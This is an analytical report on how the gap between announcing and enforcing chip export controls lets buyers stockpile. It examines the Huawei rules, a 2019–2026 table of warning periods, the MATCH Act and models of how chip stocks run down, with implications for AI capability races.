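# Stockpiling before export controls take effect, and how the delay shapes capability races

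## From announcement to effect: the stages of an export control

An export control forbids sellers to send certain goods abroad without a government license. Buyers usually learn of a new control before it takes effect, because officials debate it, newspapers report the debate, and the final text often leaves time for deliveries already under way. Buyers who expect to lose a supplier use that time to stockpile, buying more than they currently need.

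The Chinese telecoms company Huawei stockpiled chips in 2020 before a US export control took full effect. On May 15, the US Commerce Department announced that chip factories abroad that used certain American equipment would need a license to supply Huawei with chips of Huawei's own design. The department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* gave factories that had already begun making such chips 120 days to keep shipping them. Huawei took deliveries during those months, and by October it had enough chips for 5G base stations to keep supplying China's phone networks through at least 2021, according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral.

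### What a license requirement does

The goods at issue are mostly "dual-use", a term that *Part 730*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies to items with civil uses as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. BIS writes and enforces American controls on these items. The State Department controls weapons themselves, and the Treasury administers sanctions (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Congressional Research Service). Other governments run their own systems. Japan and the Netherlands control chipmaking machines, and China controls gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets.

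Most American exports don't require a license application. An exporter needs a license if the item appears on a control list for the destination country, or if BIS has singled out the buyer or the intended use. The best-known list of such buyers is the Entity List, to which BIS added Huawei in May 2019. Shipping without a required license is illegal, but BIS can grant one, so whether the requirement amounts to a ban depends on licensing policy. In September 2020 Intel had a license to sell Huawei processors while Qualcomm was still waiting for a decision on phone chips, according to Caixin's *Despite U.S. Chokehold, Huawei Has Enough Chips, Chairman Says* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites a figure of more than $100 billion for the licenses that BIS reportedly approved for Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, between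 November 2020 and April 2021. News reports that a company has been "cut off" are worth checking against licensing figures like these.

American law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, made chips that Huawei designed, and its factories relied on American machines. The May 2020 rule extended the foreign direct product rule to require an American license for chips made on such machines to a Huawei design, if the seller knew they were going to Huawei.

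### The stages, and three lags

A control typically moves from leak to official announcement, then to an effective date, the end of any grace period, enforcement, and finally some visible effect on the target. The Huawei rule went through all these stages, though some fell on the same day.

The first leak appeared at the end of November 2019 in Reuters' *US weighs new regulations to further restrict Huawei suppliers* (2019), which cited two sources. The following February, *U.S. mulls cutting Huawei off from global chip suppliers* (Alper and Freifeld, 2020) reported that officials had a draft of the measure and named TSMC as a supplier it would affect, though one source thought approval was far from certain. In March, the South China Morning Post's *Trump administration said to be preparing crackdown on Huawei's global chip supply* reported that senior officials had agreed to the measure.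 Such early warnings are not unusual. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to develop controls and that the process itself may alert companies.

The rule on Huawei in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, took effect on May 15, the day it was announced. It contained a savings clause, a provision that lets goods already in transit or on order be delivered under the old rules. Goods on the dock or at sea that day could still be delivered. Chips whose production had started before that day could ship until September 14. Because this permission had an end date, it also worked as a grace period, a fixed time after a rule is issued during which some otherwise banned dealings may continue. A temporary general license already provided a separate grace period for certain other dealings with Huawei.

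A buyer cannot assume the rules will stay the same during the delay. On August 17, four weeks before the deadline, the Commerce Department (2020) tightened the restrictions again, extending them to ready-made chips that other companies had designed. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on September 15, as its president confirmed to reporters (Jia, 2020, *TSMC Won’t Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter*).

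TSMC's halt was an act of compliance, but enforcement, in which officials find and punish violators, can come years later. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, which pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015.

An export control involves three intervals that people often confuse. The warning period is the time from the first credible public signal of the control to the day it takes effect. The legal lag is the time from the official announcement to that day. The effect lag is the time from that day to a visible change in the target's capabilities.

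For new orders of Huawei-designed chips, the warning period was 167 days and the legal lag was zero. For chips already in production, the ban applied only from mid-September, so the warning period was 289 days and the legal lag 122 (the date in the rule falls two days beyond the 120 in the press release). Huawei had to order its stockpile of in-house chips during the warning period, before the announcement, because the savings clause covered only production that had started before May 15. TSMC had been raising output of Huawei's base-station chip since late 2019, according to the Bloomberg report. A reader who looks only at the rule's effective date would conclude that Huawei had no warning, and one who looks only at the 120 days would suppose that it ordered the stockpile after the announcement.

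The length of the warning period depends partly on which signal one judges credible. The Entity List decision of May 2019 did not cover TSMC's chips, but a cautious buyer could have taken it as a reason to start stockpiling. The warning period was sixteen months if counted from that decision.

The effect lag is harder to date. Revenue at Huawei's consumer business, which includes phones, still grew 3.3% in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). In 2021 it fell by 50%, while revenue from network operators fell only 7%, according to TechNode (2022). Huawei's sale of its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 explains some of the consumer decline, and revenue is only a rough measure of capability. Still, the same rules had a large effect on one of Huawei's businesses and a small effect on another, which no one could have predicted from the legal dates alone.

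### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the chips in a warehouse tonight. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the chips that arrive each month. The stock at the end of a month equals the stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus use. If an export control stops deliveries, the stock lasts for its size divided by the rate of use. A company that uses 100 chips a month and buys 150 a month for half a year has 300 spare chips when the ban starts, enough for three months at full production or six months at half.

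A few days before the cutoff, the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2020) that he expected Huawei's advanced phone chips to run out early in 2021 if the company made phones at around its earlier rate of more than 250 million a year. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would be able to make only about 50 million phones that year. How long a stockpile lasts therefore depends partly on whether its owner rations it.

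The installed base is the chips or machines already in use in a country when an export control takes effect. Chips in a data center and machines in a chip factory stay in place and keep working for years, whereas a phone chip leaves the stock when the phone is sold. Most controls barely affect the installed base because they regulate exporting, re-exporting or handing over goods. But a government can forbid its companies to repair a machine or supply parts for it. It can also try to regulate use directly, as BIS did in May 2025 when it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere would violate American rules.

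A control on durable goods does little at first because it blocks new purchases but leaves existing stock in place. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips when a complete ban takes effect. If it keeps all of them while its rival doubles its own stock every year, the country's stock relative to the rival's halves every year. Extra chips bought during the warning period raise the level from which that decline starts.

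### The goods, and why compute matters

AI chips are processors built for the calculations AI models require, and developers link thousands of them in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. American export controls have set limits on chip performance, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker versions for China to stay within them.

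A logic die is the processor part of an AI chip before it is packaged with memory. Companies can stockpile dies separately and assemble the chips later. Huawei's Ascend 910C appears to use two dies, based on figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

Besides dies, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Few companies can make HBM, and a buyer who has stockpiled dies cannot turn them into finished AI chips without it. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C, it found TSMC dies, components from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older generation of HBM (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK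 Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

An immersion DUV scanner prints fine circuits on silicon by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. Chinese factories use these scanners for their most advanced chips because they cannot buy the newer machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Unlike a stockpiled chip, a stockpiled scanner keeps adding to the total number of chips for as long as its owner can keep it running.

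All four goods matter here because they supply compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and notes that the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers use more of it. The paper's case for controlling compute is mostly practical. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps of making them. The paper also notes that better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and that some specialized systems can do dangerous things with little compute. A given number of chips therefore does not provide a fixed level of capability, and the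 level changes while a stockpile is in use.

### Why governments allow a lag

BIS chose to allow the 120 days in the Huawei case, even though notice lets buyers stockpile. Legal procedure, the usual explanation for giving notice, did not require it. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they finalize it, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control rules from that requirement, and BIS invited comments until July 14, 2020, on a rule that was already in force. Comments do have some influence on grace periods. When Commerce extended the temporary general license for Huawei by 90 days in May 2020, it said that numerous companies, associations and individuals had written in about it, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020).

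Commerce said it allowed the delay because foreign foundries were already part-way through making Huawei's chips, and it wanted to spare them an immediate loss. A chip made to one customer's design is hard to sell to anyone else, so a sudden ban would have hurt companies whose cooperation the rule depended on, above all TSMC.

Governments also worry about their own industries. Alper and Freifeld reported fears inside the administration that the restrictions would drive innovation offshore and benefit foreign rivals, and the trade lawyer Doug Jacobson predicted in the South China Morning Post that they would hurt American companies more than Huawei. A delay reduces the harm to domestic companies and lets sellers take a last round of orders, which gives them a reason to lobby for a longer delay.

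Coordinating with allies causes delay before a control is announced. A control works poorly if the buyer can get the same goods from another country. That is why the United States and its European allies set up COCOM, a joint committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, in 1949, and why the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines. Such talks take time and let more people learn what is planned, so they lengthen the warning period even if each government puts its control into effect the day it announces it. A savings clause can be drafted to cover only work already begun, but it is much harder to draft a rule that limits buying prompted by rumors.

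### Three questions about the delay

Developers and governments often describe their position in an AI race by the capability gap, how far one developer's best models trail another's, usually in months. Export controls are meant to widen that gap, but a widely expected control may narrow it for a while if the target buys several years' worth of chips in one year before the control takes effect. It may also change how fast the leader thinks it has to move.

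A Chinese model that appears a year after a ban may have been trained on chips that arrived before the ban, in which case its quality is weak evidence of whether the ban is working. To predict when a ban's effect will show, a forecaster needs to know how large the stock is and how fast its owner is using it, but owners rarely publish this information.

The third question is how much notice an agreement to limit AI development for safety can give before the parties' build-up defeats its purpose. Such an agreement needs a baseline date, and it sets each party's limit from its stocks or output on that date. If the parties know the date in advance, each has a reason to build up before then. But they also need notice to wind down work, set up inspections and persuade their own companies to comply.

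## How much warning chip controls have given, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, the US government put most of its major chip controls into effect within days of announcing them. Buyers still usually had months of warning from press reports, company filings or talks with allies.

The table gives the dates for eight American controls, one Japanese and one Dutch. The first signal is the earliest report or official act that pointed to the company, goods or suppliers affected. Parentheses mark parts of a control that followed a different timetable. A dash means the delay before the effective date was the main allowance for buyers and sellers.

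| Control | First signal | Announced | In effect | Warning period (days) | Legal lag (days) | Main grace period or savings clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity List entry | Jan 28, 2019 | May 15, 2019 | May 16, 2019 | 108 | 1 | Temporary license for existing networks and phones, renewed until Aug 13, 2020 |
| Foundry rule on Huawei's chips | Late Nov 2019 | May 15, 2020 | May 15, 2020 (Sep 14 for chips in production) | 167 (289) | 0 (122) | Chips already in production could ship until Sep 14 |
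| October 2022 chip rules | Aug 31, 2022 | Oct 7, 2022 | Oct 21, 2022, for chips | 51 | 14 | Some assembly and testing in China until Apr 7, 2023 |
| Japan's equipment rule | Jan 27, 2023 | Mar 31, 2023 | Jul 23, 2023 | 177 | 114 | — |
| Dutch equipment rule | Jan 27, 2023 | Mar 8, 2023 | Sep 1, 2023 | 217 | 177 | Licenses for some ASML shipments until the end of 2023 |
| October 2023 chip rules | Jun 27, 2023 | Oct 17, 2023 | Nov 17, 2023 (Oct 23 for Nvidia's best chips) | 143 (118) | 31 (6) | Some machine parts made in China for foreign firms, until the end of 2025 |
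| December 2024 memory and equipment rules | Jul 31, 2024 | Dec 2, 2024 | Dec 2, 2024 (Dec 31 for some controls) | 124 (153) | 0 (29) | Delayed compliance until Dec 31 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mid-Oct 2024 | Jan 13, 2025 | Compliance due May 15, 2025; never enforced | About 210 | 122 | — |
| H20 license requirement | Jan 29, 2025 | Apr 9, 2025, by letter | Apr 9, 2025 | 70 | 0 | None |
| Remote access rule | Jul 4, 2025 (Malaysia and Thailand only) | Nov 15–16, 2026 | Nov 19, 2026 | 503 | 3–4 | 30 days for some goods en route; 90 days for some data centers |

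### Huawei's temporary licenses

In January 2019 American prosecutors unsealed charges that Huawei had deceived banks about its business in Iran. Huawei had reason to expect an export ban too, though none was mentioned in the charges. In April 2018 the Commerce Department had banned American exports to ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, for breaking a settlement over sales to Iran, and ZTE had stopped its main operations within a month.

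Huawei's Entity List entry took effect a day after the announcement. On May 20 BIS issued a 90-day temporary general license, which it renewed five times, for a total of fifteen months. The license was meant to protect Huawei's customers, including rural phone companies in the United States, and mostly covered support for networks and phones already in use. It did not let Huawei buy chips for new products, so it did not give the company extra time to stockpile them.

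### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license, effective immediately, to export its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The public learned of the control five days after it began, when Nvidia told investors on August 31. That disclosure was also the signal to everyone else that a wider rule might follow.

BIS released that rule on October 7. Controls on some chipmaking equipment took effect immediately, limits on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories took effect on October 12, and controls on AI chips and supercomputers took effect on October 21.

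Nvidia then designed two weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that the Commerce Department was considering stricter limits. On October 17, BIS released rules that covered both chips and would take effect a month later. But on October 23 it told Nvidia that the license requirement already applied to its most powerful data center chips, so the largest seller had six days instead of 31.

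Japan and the Netherlands moved more slowly. On January 27, 2023, news reports said that the two governments had agreed with Washington to restrict chipmaking machines. The Dutch trade minister described the plan to parliament on March 8, and the government published the regulation on June 30 and put it into effect on September 1. Japan published a draft list of 23 kinds of equipment on March 31, took public comments, and issued the final rule on May 23, which took effect two months later. When the United States acted alone on October 7, 2022, Chinese chipmakers might have guessed that allied controls would follow. Counted from that date, they had 289 days of warning for the Japanese rule and 329 for the Dutch one.

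The Dutch government has sometimes given much less warning. On September 6, 2024, it announced a license requirement for two older models of immersion DUV scanner, effective the next day. The United States had already claimed control over sales of those models to some Chinese factories, so the Dutch step mainly moved the licensing from Washington to The Hague. When the Dutch government extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025, it gave 76 days' warning.

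### From the memory rules to the H20

The rules of December 2024 followed months of press reports. Bloomberg reported at the end of July that officials were considering limits on China's access to HBM, and several expected release dates passed before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted. The rules took effect immediately on December 2, although companies had until December 31 to comply with some of the controls, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The Federal Register printed one of the rules, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), three days after it took effect.

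Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of further rules that came within weeks, at the end of the Biden administration and the start of the Trump administration. The broadest was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers.

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies about four months to comply, the longest legal lag of any American control in the table. The administration that wrote it left office a week after the announcement, and industry and allied governments protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before compliance was due, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. A long lag can therefore give opponents time to end a control altogether, which a buyer deciding how much to stockpile has to consider.

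Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. In late January 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing restrictions on the chip. On April 9 NPR reported that the White House had dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. That same day the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which Nvidia disclosed on April 15. The NPR report could therefore have led buyers to stop stockpiling too early.

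In January 2026 BIS loosened its licensing policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that cannot import the best AI chips can rent them in data centers abroad. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday, November 15. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday, and it took effect on Thursday, November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU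 Remote Access* (2026).

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The amount is significant if total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, reaches 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators must add together data centers that work as a single network. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

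BIS included two delays. A savings clause lets goods already en route arrive within 30 days if they meet certain conditions. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so slow processing by BIS would leave them less time to apply. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is future export restrictions.

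Customers cannot stockpile rented compute as they can chips, because unused computing time is lost. A Chinese developer can bring training runs forward into the 90 days and keep the resulting models, but only up to what the data centers can supply in that time. The grace period covers only services that had started before the rule's publication, so data centers had three or four days after its release to sign up new customers and start serving them. Few could have reached the threshold that quickly unless they had idle chips.

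The rule also added a general license requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Companies had long warning of controls on Malaysia and Thailand, because Bloomberg had described a draft rule for those two countries in July 2025. It is less clear how much warning they had of the rest of the rule. The law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), while Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others. BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but had not settled what the replacement would contain.

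### The MATCH Act's 150 days

Congress is considering a much slower control on chipmaking machines, the MATCH Act. It would press allied countries to match American restrictions and extend American controls to their exports if they did not. It would most affect ASML, the Dutch maker of the scanners that Chinese factories depend on, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on April 2, would give American agencies 60 days after the bill becomes law to list the equipment and factories to be covered. By day 150, they would have to certify that all allied supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not. They would then have to issue regulations extending American controls for the named countries, with no separate deadline. The agencies could extend the 150 days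 once, by up to 90 more. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced eleven days later, has the same two periods.

The drafters expected stockpiling. To get the extension, officials would have to certify that it served national security even though China might use the time to stockpile machines, and report what they had done to prevent that. Neither bill requires officials to take steps against stockpiling during the first 150 days. Both bills also name types of machine that the controls must cover, including all immersion DUV scanners, so Chinese factory managers have known since April which machines to buy first.

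The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered for a committee meeting on April 22, allowed even more time. It gave allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and let the agencies decide which machines to cover. The committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

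The bill's supporters then tried to pass it as part of a larger bill. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate version of the annual defense bill would include it, along with two bills on AI chips. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for including the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the version under discussion gave allies 150 days. That version would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the April bills would have banned such work at the factories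 they covered. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

The bill's introduction had given Chinese factories 247 days of warning by December 5. If the bill had become law that day and the agencies had used the full 150 days, the warning would have totaled 397 days, longer than for any control in the table except the partly leaked rule of November 2026. The agencies could act before the deadline, but that would cut short the negotiations that the 150 days are meant to allow.

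The MATCH Act differs from the November rule mostly because it depends on other governments. BIS can restrict American chips on its own, but the MATCH Act needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to change their own rules or accept American ones. In 2023, Japan took 114 days to put its controls into effect after announcing them, and the Netherlands took 177, though both had already agreed to act. The MATCH Act's 150 days therefore leave diplomats little time to reach an agreement and carry it out, although they give Chinese buyers plenty of time to stockpile.

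### Acting without notice

BIS has two main ways to impose a control at short notice. The first is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The November 2026 rule was in force two months before its comment deadline of January 19, 2027. BIS can still correct mistakes afterwards. In April 2024 it corrected the October 2023 rules and included a savings clause for goods already en route on April 4, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

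The second is an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a license to export a certain item, or to supply a certain customer or use. The letter binds only that company, and BIS does not have to publish it, so it can take effect before buyers know it exists. Buyers can learn of a public rule in advance if someone leaks the draft, even if the rule takes effect immediately on publication. The letters to Nvidia became public because the company has to tell investors about events that could affect its results.

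The House substitute for the MATCH Act would have BIS use such letters for a different purpose, to explain new obligations and penalties to the heads of foreign equipment companies when it extends controls to their machines.

### What speed costs

Rules issued without consultation often leave companies unsure what they may do, and sometimes even when the rules start. An early alert in the National Law Review said that the 2023 chip rule would take effect on November 16, a day earlier than the effective date BIS finally published. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In between, as Morrison Foerster noted, companies did not know whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. The firm also called some of BIS's new claims about the legality of past data center deals significant but contestable,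 so operators may now worry about contracts they signed before there was any rule.

Companies that are unsure what a rule covers tend to stop more business than the law requires. When the October 2022 rules came out, ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which work was still legal. In May 2025 BIS sent letters about chip-design software to Synopsys and its main competitors. Synopsys halted sales in China, and BIS withdrew the restriction about five weeks later. Over-compliance can temporarily strengthen a control, since the buyer loses goods it could legally have bought. It also harms companies whose cooperation the government may need for later controls.

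The damage to allied support is harder to attribute to the speed of controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in reporting such disputes, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, described similar objections from the Dutch government. The Dutch also have a commercial reason to object, as *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. But the bill they oppose offers months of notice, and a longer delay would not resolve their complaint about American control over Dutch exports.

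The events of 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of the disadvantage of acting alone. The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and its allies Japan and the Netherlands followed nine to eleven months later. In the meantime, Chinese factories could still buy many of those allies' machines.

### Whether the lags have shortened

Legal lags show no clear trend toward getting shorter. The lag for the main part of the control was four days or less in five of the eight American cases, including the first two, which had lags of one day in 2019 and none in 2020. The longest American lag came in 2025. The purpose of the control explains the differences better than the year does. Officials allowed more time when foreign governments had to write rules or when companies around the world had to set up new compliance systems. Officials allowed little or no time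 when they wanted to stop particular sales to China.

Warning periods stayed much longer than legal lags. The median warning period for the ten controls is about five months, and it changes little without the November 2026 rule, whose first signal covered only two countries. The median excludes leaks about controls that never followed. A buyer who reads a leak doesn't know whether a control will follow, so even a buyer with five months' warning may not be certain of the control for all of that time.

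The two shortest warning periods, 51 and 70 days, both involved letters to Nvidia. Press reports preceded the 2025 letter, but the 2022 letter came without a specific public warning. Some Chinese buyers may already have been preparing by then, though, because they had seen what happened to Huawei.

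## How much a buyer stockpiles and how long the stock lasts

A buyer who hears that an export control may be coming must decide how much to order before knowing whether it will. Ordering early costs money whether or not the control takes effect, but if it does, running short costs more. How much the buyer stockpiles depends on how they weigh those costs and on how much the seller can deliver in time.

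### The buyer's decision

Companies hold some inventory even when nobody threatens their supply. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the standard aim of inventory management as minimizing expected total ordering, holding and shortage costs. In the simplest model, with steady demand and reliable supply, the best order size is √(2kλ/h), where k is the fixed cost of placing an order, λ is yearly demand and h is the cost of holding one unit for a year. A company that uses 1,200 chips a month, pays $10,000 per order and spends $2,400 a year to hold each chip would order about 350 at a time, enough for about nine days.

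A possible export control gives the company a reason to hold far more. It has to estimate how likely the control is and how far one more unit's worth would exceed its normal price once supply stops (the unit's scarcity value). Holding the unit costs the company interest, storage and the value the unit loses as better ones appear. The company should keep adding units until the last one's scarcity value, multiplied by the chance of the control, equals the cost of holding it.

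Nvidia charged roughly $12,000 for its H20 chip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Holding a chip at that price for six months might cost a buyer $1,200, made up of $480 in interest, $120 in storage and insurance, and $600 in lost value. If the chip would be worth $24,000 after a ban, its scarcity value is $12,000. The holding cost is a tenth of that, so buying early is worthwhile when the chance of a ban is above 10%.

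Each further chip is worth a little less, because owners put the first ones to the most valuable uses. Suppose a ban would leave buyers 600,000 chips short, and scarcity value falls evenly from $12,000 for the first of those chips to zero for the last. Buyers would want no extra chips at a 10% chance of a ban, 300,000 at 20%, 480,000 at 50%, and 540,000 if the ban were certain.

High holding costs can make the best stockpile zero. *Pandemic risk management* (2020) models ventilator reserves and derives the best initial stock as a weighted average of projected shortages, reduced to reflect holding costs and never below zero. A government with little money may rationally hold nothing and face the shortage when it comes, and so may a small AI company that borrows at high interest rates.

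A government may also want companies to hold more than they would choose to. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* cites a result from research on embargoes that if a larger stockpile makes an embargo less likely, every buyer benefits, so private companies hold less than would be best for the country. It is unclear whether this applies to chips. A large Chinese stockpile might persuade American officials that a ban would achieve little, but visible stockpiling might also persuade them to act sooner.

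### Why a rumor can be enough

In the example above, raising the chance of a ban from 10% to 20% adds more to demand than raising it from 20% to 100%. The most valuable chips are worth holding even if a ban is unlikely, so buyers want those first. The exact figures depend on how quickly scarcity value falls. A leak can trigger stockpiling without convincing buyers that a control is coming, as long as it raises the chance above the level at which holding the first units is worthwhile.

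Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because most major American chip controls have taken effect within days of their announcement. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes Chinese companies stockpiling whenever they expect new restrictions.

American importers reacted similarly to a small risk before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Every year the US government decided whether to renew low tariffs on Chinese goods. Importers knew when the decision would come and how far tariffs would rise without renewal, but not how likely that was. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports rose before the decision and fell after renewal, with a swing equal to 62% of the possible tariff increase. Yet the paper estimates that importers put the chance of non-renewal at only about 3.2% a year.

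They inferred that probability from the buying itself, so the estimate depends on their model. In that model, stockpiling is directly proportional to the probability, as VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* explains. A tariff raises a good's price by a known amount, whereas a ban can make the good unavailable, so a ban should cause more stockpiling at the same probability.

### When the seller sets the limit

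Buyers often want more than the seller can deliver. If a chipmaker can supply 50,000 chips a month beyond its normal orders, buyers can get at most 200,000 extra chips during a four-month warning period. Buyers in the example would want at least that many at any chance of a ban above 15%. Above that threshold, news that a ban has become more likely does not get them any more chips.

Chipmakers cannot expand output quickly, so a buyer who orders late can get only chips that are already in stock or in production. Production takes roughly 120 days, judging by the time the Commerce Department gave foundries to finish Huawei's chips in 2020. The buyer also competes with other customers for supply. Epoch AI notes reports of a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023, when Chinese companies were buying the weaker H800.

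Some of the extra demand then raises prices instead of deliveries. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold the H800 for $25,000 to $35,000. It also cites an article that reported street prices of $35,000 to $69,000, though it considers the top of that range unrepresentative. Even so, a scarcity premium of several thousand dollars per chip seems realistic.

A small surge in sales is weak evidence that buyers doubted a control would come, since the seller may have had no extra stock to sell. The length of the warning period matters most when supply limits how much buyers can get, because each extra month of warning adds another month of deliveries.

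### How the stock runs down

After the control takes effect, the buyer still receives some goods from domestic factories, licensed sales or smuggling, and loses others to failure and obsolescence. Let K be the stock before the surge, S the surge, g the number of units that arrive each month after the control, and d the share of the stock that the buyer loses each month. After t months,

stock = g/d + (K + S − g/d)e^(−dt)

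The term g/d is the stock level at which arrivals replace losses. If each month 10,000 chips arrive and the buyer loses 2% of its stock, that level is 500,000, because 2% of 500,000 is 10,000. The rest of the formula is the gap between the starting stock and that level, multiplied by e^(−dt), the share of the gap that remains after t months. At a loss rate of 2% a month, about 62% of the gap remains after two years.

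Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips, its companies buy an extra 200,000 during a four-month warning period, and g and d are as above. The stock starts at 1,200,000 and stays above 1,000,000 for about 17 months. After 24 months it is about 933,000, compared with about 809,000 without the surge, so about 124,000 of the extra 200,000 chips remain. The surge delays the whole decline by about 17 months, which means that at any later date the country has the stock it would otherwise have had 17 months earlier.

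The table assumes that companies buy 50,000 extra chips a month until the control takes effect, and it varies the warning period and the loss rate. Each cell shows how long the stock stays above 1,000,000 chips and how many of the extra chips remain after 24 months.

| Warning period (surge) | 1% lost a month | 2% lost a month | 4% lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (100,000) | Always; 79,000 | 9 months; 62,000 | 3 months; 38,000 |
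| 4 months (200,000) | Always; 157,000 | 17 months; 124,000 | 6 months; 77,000 |
| 8 months (400,000) | Always; 315,000 | 29 months; 248,000 | 11 months; 153,000 |

If the buyer loses 1% of its chips each month, the stock never falls below its old level, because 10,000 new chips a month replace the losses from a million. At 4%, the stock stays above that level for less than a year, even with eight months' warning.

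Experts disagree about which loss rate fits AI chips. A rate of 2% a month gives an average life of 50 months, within the three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely. Nvidia defended an estimate of four to six years in November 2025, while critics put the realistic life at two or three, according to SpaceDaily. The critics' figure is closer to the 4% column. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives one to three years but relies partly on one unnamed Google architect. The 1% column is close to the rate of physical failure alone, since SpaceDaily cites a Meta study with an annual failure rate of 9%, or about 0.8% a month.

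A constant loss rate is a simplification. Companies may retire chips of the same age at about the same time, in which case the chips bought in a surge would keep most of their value for several years and then lose it quickly.

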